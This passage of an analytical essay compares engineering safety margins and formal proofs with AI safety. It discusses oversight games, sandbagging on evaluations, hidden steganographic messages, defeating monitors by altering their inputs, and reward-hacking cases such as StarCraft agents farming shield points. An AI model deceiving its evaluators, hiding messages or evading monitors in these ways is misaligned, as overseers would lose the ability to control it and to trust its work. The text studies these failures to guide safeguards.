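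The search in this example varies the load but not the beam. If the searcher also had 1,000 beams, each with its own random load, the chance of at least one beam failing would be about 94%. A criminal who tries one trick on a thousand companies is in the same position, because he needs only one of them to be vulnerable.

### A load from the side

A thicker beam helps only if the chosen load pushes in the direction the engineer considered. A column that can carry 300 tonnes from above may topple under a sideways push of five tonnes if nobody braced it. The reliability index doesn't reflect this risk, because R and S both measure vertical force.

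Suppose that one load in 10,000 comes from the side, and that every such load brings the column down. For random loads, the chance of failure rises from 0.28% to 0.29%, which almost no test programme could detect. But a searcher looking for a load that breaks the column will almost certainly find a sideways one among 100,000 candidates. Doubling the column's vertical strength would not prevent the collapse, because the model behind the safety margin leaves out sideways loads.

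### Two nuclear calculations

Some physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might fuse nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* recounts how calculations by Emil Konopinski, and then by Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, settled the question before the test of July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report the following year.

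At each temperature, the three physicists compared the rate at which nitrogen fusion releases energy with the rate at which hot electrons radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so they defined a "safety factor" as the ratio of losses to gains. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, and the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react about as often as their physical size allows, that each reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts, and that all of this energy would stay where it was released.

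Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the safety factor fell to a minimum of about 1.6 as the temperature rose, which the physicists called the only disquieting feature of their result. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they added that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach such temperatures, and that in a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy to light through Compton scattering, which would provide "a further safety factor".

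The physicists' factor of 1.6 supports a stronger conclusion than the beam's 1.5, though the numbers are close. The beam's factor compares average strength with average load. The physicists calculated theirs for the worst temperature, using assumptions that already favoured ignition. If their model was right, even someone who wanted to ignite the atmosphere could not have done so by building a hotter bomb.

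The sideways load here would be some other way for the air to burn. The 1946 report concedes that a less simple mode of burning remained a distant possibility, and calls for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California found that setting off the oceans would require seawater with about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

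The designers of a later American bomb treated an uncertain reaction in the opposite way. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. That was 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The fallout fell over 7,000 square miles and, according to the Nuclear Museum, contaminated people on nearby atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

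The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers were counting on, and most of the rest was lithium-7, a slightly heavier form. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert. But when tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, fuses with deuterium, it produces very fast neutrons that can break a lithium-7 nucleus into helium and tritium. The extra tritium then fuelled more fusion.

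The yield was 2.5 times the top of the predicted range. A safety factor of three on the yield would have covered the excess, even though nobody had foreseen its cause. Margins are valuable in practice because they protect against unknown causes, as long as the effect shows up in the quantity that has the margin. Konopinski and his colleagues had allowed for their unmeasured reaction by assuming something close to the worst, whereas the Bravo designers had in effect assumed that theirs would not happen.

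A single test exposed this gap by accident, because the overlooked isotope made up more than half of the lithium. Random events soon expose a gap that common, but they may take centuries to expose one that depends on a rare combination of conditions. A search for the highest yield could find either kind.

### Selecting on a proxy

People selecting for a quality can rarely measure it directly. A school that wants good teachers may select them by their pupils' exam results, which depend on the teaching and on many other things. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law now means, more generally, that a measure becomes less reliable once people select on it.

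In the simplest statistical model, each candidate has a true value V and a score U = V + X, where X is an independent error. The candidate with the highest score probably has both a high value and a large error in its favour. If V and X are both normal with a mean of zero, the error makes up, on average, σX²/(σV² + σX²) of the winning score. When the two standard deviations are equal, that share is half, so the winning score is on average twice the winner's true value. The winner's value still rises on average as the search widens, and anyone who knows the two standard deviations can correct for the overstatement.

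Errors with heavy tails do far more damage. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that the error exceeds any number x above 1 with a probability of 1/x², while the value is still normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Error | Candidates | Typical error of the winner | Average value of the winner |
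|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | about 40 | about 0.1 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | about 1,200 | less than 0.01 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the largest error is so big that differences in value hardly affect which candidate wins. The winner's value is therefore close to a random candidate's, and it gets closer as the search widens. A wider margin also helps much less, because multiplying the number of candidates by 1,000 multiplies the typical winning error by about 32, whereas in the normal case it adds only about 1.

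Whether this applies to an AI system depends on whether the value or the error has the heavier tail. If a few options are far better than the rest, hard selection will find them. If a grader can award only marks from 0 to 10, its marks can't be off by more than 10. But if a bug in a game lets a program earn unlimited points, the error has a heavy tail, and trained systems do find such bugs.

One remedy applies the safety margin to the search. In a method called quantilization, the system picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one ordinary option in a million is disastrous, at most one in 100,000 of the top tenth can be, even if every disastrous option scores well. This bound requires no assumption about tails. However, the system gives up most of the benefit of searching hard, and the method protects only where disastrous options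 are already rare.

### Margins in rules for AI

An engineer who designs a crane can look up the required factor of safety in a standard. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogued risks and safeguards that writers of AI standards could copy into their standards. They consider deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable to be arguably the hardest step, because it combines technical and moral judgement. In mature fields, approved standards may already contain the principles and threshold values for this decision. General-purpose AI lacks such standards, so a standard that requires a margin of safety for it has to specify what the margin measures and how large it should be.

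The European Union's guidance includes a safety margin but settles neither point. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies with the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, a company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas.

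The Code's examples for these areas match the problems discussed so far quite closely. For the sources of risk, the example is that a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. For the assessment itself, the example is that it may not have revealed everything the model can do. For the safeguards, the example is "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A bridge code does not need to cover this last risk, because loads do not disable a bridge's safeguards.

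The Code gives no formula or minimum for the margin. A company must describe its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, together with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This is useful because a regulator can check a written assumption. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, so they cannot change the limit when a release is due. The Code is voluntary. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act, but Meta declined to sign.

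Some companies had already put numbers on their margins. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The company committed to repeating its tests after every fourfold increase and designing them to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. This margin holds if ability rises smoothly with effective compute and the tests measure it fully. A model that recognized a test and deliberately underperformed would reduce the margin without anyone noticing.

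### The Compton constant

Tegmark and his students called for a calculation that would replace the margin with a probability, the "Compton constant", which is the chance that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. The 1946 report gives a ratio, 1.6, and a list of pessimistic assumptions, and readers have to judge how likely those assumptions are to be wrong. It contains no probability, although accounts of Compton's original estimate usually give a figure of about three in a million.

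Tegmark's group started from contests between an AI and its overseer and gave each side an Elo rating, the measure of strength that chess players use. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), so a player 400 points behind can expect to win about 9% of the time. The formula has much the same structure as the reliability index, since the difference between two strengths determines the chance of failure.

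The researchers then measured how models performed in four games, including a debate and a task in which the overseer looks for a backdoor hidden in computer code. They also calculated how well a chain of overseers might do, with each AI supervising a slightly stronger one. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the best chains would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game and about 9% to 14% of the time in the others.

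The advantage of this approach over the beam formula is that the measured success rate already reflects a load somebody has chosen, because the stronger player is trying to win. However, the player can choose only among the moves the game allows. A real system might copy itself elsewhere or win over an employee, and those moves would be sideways loads. The spread between the four games also makes the constant uncertain. If oversight succeeds half the time in one game and a tenth of the time in another at the same difference in rating, the constant depends heavily on which game resembles the real situation, and there is no agreed way to tell which one does.

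### How long a margin lasts

So far the load has come from a fixed distribution. But AI capabilities are rising, which erodes a safety margin even if nothing searches for its weak points. METR measures this growth with the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is one half.

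Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that a company designs its safeguards for models with four times today's horizon. Four is two doublings, so the best models will use up the margin in about seven months. In general, a margin lasts for the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its size. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which gives somewhat longer periods:

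| Margin in time horizon | Lasts, if doubling takes 3.6 months | Lasts, if doubling takes 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 4.3 months |
| 4 times | 7 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 14 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 29 months |

Even a hundredfold margin, which would be excessive for a bridge, lasts only about two years. The EU Code requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months after a model goes on the market, and at the current rate the horizon grows about tenfold in that time. The Code also requires a full risk assessment before each new model's release. A released model doesn't follow the trend unless someone updates it or gives it better tools. The table therefore shows how soon newer models will outgrow a set of safeguards, and is less informative about the model the company designed them for.

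The calculation also assumes that time horizons can be compared by ratio, as loads in tonnes can, which is generous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly increases between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, well past that range, so equal multiples may be more comparable in future if the pattern continues on longer tasks.

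The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the variation between people. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a nominal fourfold margin is really 1.7-fold and lasts about three months instead of seven.

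A time horizon is also a proxy for danger. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messier ones, which suggests that the horizon overstates what models can do in practice. But a 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again and much too low for a safeguard that has to work every time. Safety engineers would like to know the horizon at 99% reliability, but METR does not report it because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

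### Limits that a model cannot move

Defenders of margins can reply that all these difficulties concern quantities that an AI system or its developers can push upward, and that some quantities have a ceiling. Suppose a mechanical stop keeps any load over 220 off the beam. Someone who searches through a million or even a billion candidate loads still cannot put more than 220 on it. The chance of failure is then at most the chance that the beam's strength is below 220, which is 2.7 standard deviations below the average strength. That chance is about 0.4%, compared with 46% for the worst of a million loads without the stop.

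AI systems can have stops of this kind. A business that gives an AI agent a prepaid card with $500 on it cannot lose more than $500 through the card, however capable the agent is. A data centre can limit an experiment to a fixed number of chips and cut the power after an hour. These limits do not depend on the model's goals or on how it has changed since its last test, and the owner can set them with an ordinary margin, for example by loading the card with a fifth of what the business could afford to lose. For harms that scale with money or computation, the reply seems right.

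A hard limit on an AI model works only if the model can't change it or get around it. An agent with a $500 card might persuade an employee to add money, find another card number in the company's files, or earn money of its own. The owner has to block each of these routes. A limit written in the agent's own instructions is much weaker than one the bank enforces, because the agent may ignore or rewrite its instructions.

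A ceiling on a resource may also fail to limit the harm. An email that tricks someone into revealing a password takes almost no resources to send. And the same amount of computation achieves more as methods improve. CSET notes that the EU currently classes a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. A model trained later with fewer operations could be more capable than one above that threshold today, so a ceiling on computation would have to be lowered over time to give the same protection.

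The card's limit holds because the balance starts at or above zero and the bank refuses any payment that would take it below zero. That makes the limit an invariant, so no sequence of payments, however cleverly chosen, can break it as long as every payment goes through the bank.

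## Proofs that a system stays within bounds

Physics supplied the first invariants. Suppose a roller-coaster car with no motor starts from rest 30 metres above the ground. Its total energy cannot increase, so on any track that stays above ground it cannot climb higher than 30 metres or go faster than about 24 metres per second. Someone who spent years designing tracks to beat those limits would fail unless he added a motor, which the proof assumes the car doesn't have.

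Natural-experiment bounds and margins of safety both depend on which cases turn up. A proof covers every case its premises allow, including those an adversary would choose, so it needs no indifference assumption within those premises. The premises themselves may still fail if something is looking for a way around them.

### From energy to barriers

Many systems have no useful conserved quantity, so engineers construct one that behaves like energy. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the method in 1892. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else, and this number falls along every path the system can take. A system that starts where V is 5 can therefore never reach a state where V is 6.

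A barrier certificate is less demanding, because it only has to separate safe states from unsafe ones. It is a function B that is zero or less at every starting state, above zero at every unsafe state, and falling whenever it equals zero. The system cannot reach an unsafe state, because B would first have to rise past zero, and it is always falling at that point.

For example, let x be the number of degrees by which a chemical tank is hotter than its target temperature (negative if it is colder), with time in minutes. The tank drifts back towards the target at a rate equal to x, while sunlight, draughts and pumps heat or cool it at a rate u. The rate of change of x is then

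x′ = −x + u

Suppose u stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and the tank is unsafe if it is more than one degree from its target. Let B = x² − 1, which is positive exactly when the tank is unsafe. B changes at the rate 2x(−x + u), which equals −2 + 2u at x = 1 and −2 − 2u at x = −1. Both are at most −1, so B falls at both edges of the safe range, and a tank that starts within one degree of its target stays there forever.

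Suppose u can reach 2. At x = 1, B can then rise at a rate of 2, so the argument fails. A tank that starts on target and receives constant heating of 2 passes the one-degree limit after about 42 seconds. The proof is still valid, but it applies only if u stays within 0.5.

Random variation in u might never reveal that the premise is false. If u flips at random between 2 and −2 every hundredth of a minute, the heating and cooling nearly cancel, and the temperature has a standard deviation of about 0.14 degrees. The limit is then seven standard deviations away, and an operator could watch for years without seeing the temperature pass it. An optimizer that gained from a hot tank could push the temperature past the limit simply by holding u at 2.

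The same proof works for any limit on u below 1, and this margin lets the engineers underestimate the disturbance by nearly a factor of two. But the proof assumes that the equation stays the same, which may not be true if the controller rewrites itself.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes this approach as the traditional one in robotics, aerospace and autonomous vehicles. Engineers define a safe set of states and show that the system never leaves it. Learned components make this much harder. The tank has one variable and one short equation, but a camera produces millions of pixels, and nobody can write down the equation that connects a street scene to a steering command.

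### What a proof takes for granted

Some premises are physical laws and some are mathematical theorems. The rest are assumptions about hardware, people or computational difficulty (how long a certain kind of problem takes to solve). A comment under the post *Provably safe AI* defends a proposal by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and calls mathematical proof and the laws of physics the "only two absolute guarantees" available. The table shows how a capable optimizer might get around each kind of premise.

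| Premise | Example | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Energy is conserved | None, unless physicists have the law wrong |
| Mathematical theorem | If u stays within 0.5, x² falls at the edge | None, though a program that checks proofs may have bugs |
| Hardware | The chip carries out its instructions as designed | Tampering, hidden circuits, physical side effects |
| People | Staff refuse improper requests | Persuasion, bribery, blackmail |
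| Computational difficulty | Nobody can forge this signature in a reasonable time | A faster method |

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) addresses this concern by arguing that today's best theories appear completely accurate within certain domains, and that a safety requirement can include keeping the system within those domains. This seems right for any system in the near future.

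A safety proof is more likely to be undermined by wrong facts than by wrong physical laws. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its yield because they misjudged how lithium-7 would react, and explaining the error required no new physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on what human cells contain.

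Assumptions about hardware have already failed in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems, whose software is mathematically proven to meet its specification, by exploiting the physical properties of the chips that run it. The proofs remained valid, but the chips did not behave as the proofs assumed.

### Problems that turned out to be easier

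Cryptography depends on assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. A digital signature, for example, lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Security proofs for signature schemes usually show that nobody can forge a signature if a particular problem takes too long to solve. Cryptographers haven't proved that the problem takes that long, but they accept it largely because able people have tried to solve the problem for years and failed.

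AI weakened two such premises in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which for a 128-bit key would cut an attacker's work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64.

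In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

The stationarity assumption therefore held throughout, since the mathematics did not change between the day experts approved these schemes and the day the models found the flaws. A stronger search found what weaker searches had missed. The joint statement adds that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. This record has the same limit as the physicists' record of cosmic rays, because it covers only attackers about as able as those who have already tried. The two companies are moving to newer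 standards based on different mathematics without these weaknesses, but the new standards also depend on some problem being hard.

### The case for provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes letting powerful AI act only through software and hardware that provably meet human requirements, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Its main tool is proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. A computer checks the proof first and runs the program only if the check succeeds.

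Under this arrangement, people do not need to trust, or even understand, the AI that wrote the program, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker that is only 300 lines long. They expect society to rely on ordinary code instead of neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would translate these into code that people can check.

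The plan extends to machines. Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to design and release a virus. In the world Tegmark and Omohundro describe, the design program would not produce an unproven sequence, the DNA synthesizer would not make it, and the drones would not fly. They compare such hardware to the laws of physics because a program could no more run on it without approval than a perpetual motion machine could work in our universe. The comparison is accurate for programs running on the hardware, but the hardware belongs in a lower row of the table. It would check cryptographic signatures, for example, so someone who could forge them might get unapproved code accepted.

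Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be some way to violate that property, and a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

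The argument is sound for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but it is about whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so a safe system may have no proof short enough to write down, and an unsafe one may have a flaw that is just as hard to reach. Failing to find a proof is a reason for concern, particularly as attackers improve, but it doesn't show that an attacker will succeed.

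Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, broadened the idea in 2024 into a programme they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would include a rule against collisions.

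The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They want at least level 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked. They also allow for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model has at least a (1 − ε)^n chance of being safe in reality. For 10,000 steps, that lower bound is 99% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in 10,000.

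An optimizer changes ε, just as it changes the chance of a flaw in the collider arguments. If actions score well precisely where the model is wrong, an ε estimated from ordinary operation will be too low, so the bound is valid only if ε already accounts for the system's own choices.

### Modelling the world

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even flawless code would leave about 80% of the risk.

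Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, likened the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

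Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is a sound overapproximation. Such a model includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus enter a cell, it is harmless, and this can be shown without simulating a whole body. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

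Her example makes the problem much simpler, but it also narrows the claim. Dickson points out that a sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which a test for viral entry would not catch. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a still simpler rule, under which the synthesizer would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A computer can verify that rule without any biology, but the proof would then depend on a premise about people, that the board's judgement is sound.

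The world the AI acts on also includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. This is sound if the set is large enough, but if it includes everything a persuasive AI could talk someone into doing, hardly any useful system will pass. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind, and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid.

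Self-driving cars lie somewhere in between. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to prove such systems safe in every possible scenario. They would instead prove that the failure rate is below a threshold, such as the one in a billion per flight hour expected of aircraft. They divide the environment into naturalistic variables, such as weather, which the system hardly affects, and adversarial variables, which respond to the system. For the adversarial variables, the proof has to assume a reasonable worst case.

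This division applies the indifference assumption only where it is plausible, provided each variable is on the right side. He and colleagues treat the behaviour of surrounding drivers as naturalistic, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A failure rate proved with today's drivers might therefore not hold in a few years.

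Dalrymple and colleagues have one more argument for optimism. An AI could take control from humans only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such an AI is possible, so is a good world model. But the AI's model would have to be accurate only along one successful path, whereas a safety proof has to cover every possible path. People might also be unable to read the AI's model.

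### Defining harm and trusting the inputs

A proof also needs an exact definition of what it rules out. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to any easily measured substitute for harm, so specifications for capable systems may have to be very accurate.

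In many cases, though, engineers can avoid defining harm in general. Ammann describes pairing an advanced controller that nobody fully understands with a simple backup that engineers trust. The verifier only has to show that, over the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. Engineers still have to define safe states for that one machine, which is far easier than defining human welfare.

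An AI might also hide something harmful in a correct answer. If a scheduling problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, the AI can send an accomplice a ten-bit message by choosing among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Physical inputs are harder to secure. Dickson observes that even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesizer does not establish that the actual machine matches the design in the proof. Someone would have to inspect every wire and transistor, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip charges a little each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. They list reliable sensors and tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

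In the meantime, engineers can monitor the premises while the system runs. Suppose the tank has settled within half a degree of its target when u jumps to 2. The temperature will take about 24 seconds to drift outside the safe range, so a monitor that detects the jump and cuts the heating within 20 seconds keeps the tank safe even though the premise has failed. But the monitor needs an accurate reading of u, and an optimizer that can alter the reading can defeat both the proof and the monitor.

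The guarantee is conditional, and a monitor checks whether the condition still holds. Monitoring is therefore useful even to someone who believes in the guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under Ammann's post, approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless for such a person. His stronger objection is that the programme is "vaporware", and he asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research agency, was funding projects to test the idea.

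### Proofs written by AI

Progress since then has been fastest in software. Tegmark's group works on what it calls vericoding, in which AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Automatic verification had improved from 68% to 96% in a year. The group was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Such an app could be free of whole classes of bugs, but the privacy of its messages would still depend on how hard its encryption is to break.

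In 2026, machine-checked proof became an everyday tool for mathematicians. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

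In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro named writing the code and proving it correct as the two hard steps in their plan, and correctly predicted that AI would soon help with both. Dickson accepted that AI would probably improve theorem proving, but argued that the greatest difficulties were modelling the world and specifying what is safe. The 2026 results do not contradict him on that point. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

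The October papers show that a valid proof can prove something other than the intended result. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main result, according to a passage from Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mathstodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary in the paper rather than the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could easily have assumed that it did.

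Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof, and Xena recommends extra tests for code written by AI. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI but warns that rushing to put all of mathematics into systems like Lean could do lasting damage.

Software specifications can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this specification. The programmer can fix this by requiring the output to contain exactly the items in the input, but only if they notice the omission. Training that rewarded a model for every program that passed would favour the empty-list program, because it is the shortest and the easiest to verify.

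## Experiments on whether learned systems find and use the gaps

The sorting program that returns an empty list is an invented example, but researchers have run into many real ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that did something their designers had not foreseen. The accounts come from the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 are new, told by the scientists themselves. Many involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn the most reward.

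### Shields, boundaries and radio waves

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019, sets up small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate learning agent controlling each soldier. To encourage the agents to win, the designers gave them points for every hit point or shield point an enemy lost. But soldiers of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. The agents learned to spare Protoss soldiers they could have killed, let their shields recover, and damage them again, because only living enemies could yield more points. The damage count was accurate, but it no longer had much to do with winning.

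In other experiments on the same benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues left out these intermediate points. Rewards rose during training, as they would if the agents were learning to fight, and the researchers thought they were. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the learning software could control them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at the game, then took control of the soldiers. The score now measured the right thing, but the built-in player was earning it instead of the agents. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over.

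The third account is an older experiment with physical circuits. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies a design and keeps the best-scoring versions, to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They left out capacitors, the components that usually set the rhythm, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded circuits for producing any output signal, reaching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and keeping a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a high score.

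Every part of that circuit obeyed well-known physics. A proof about the circuit diagram would not have covered the solution, because the diagram did not include the computers across the room. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution in real hardware can exploit any physical characteristic of the circuit or its surroundings that influences the circuit's behavior. This is a problem for proofs that assume hardware works as designed, and here it arose without an attacker.

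Proofs that rely on a model of the world face a similar difficulty. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one neural network to imitate the video game Doom and another to play inside the imitation. The player found ways to move that prevented the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a player seeks out situations where the imitation is wrong, usually because the imitation's training data included nothing like them.

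An optimizer can also use up a safety margin without finding a gap. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. As Germany, it built fleets instead of armies and left its western border weak, which usually worked because France did not attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks people could improve their average results by copying it, but he won't play the full opening. Dharna and colleagues observe that human experts may keep a wide margin to get consistent results, while a program that maximizes its average reward operates at the edge of that margin. If keeping a margin lowers the score, training will tend to remove it, unless the reward also counts the full harm of rare disasters.

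### How often it happens

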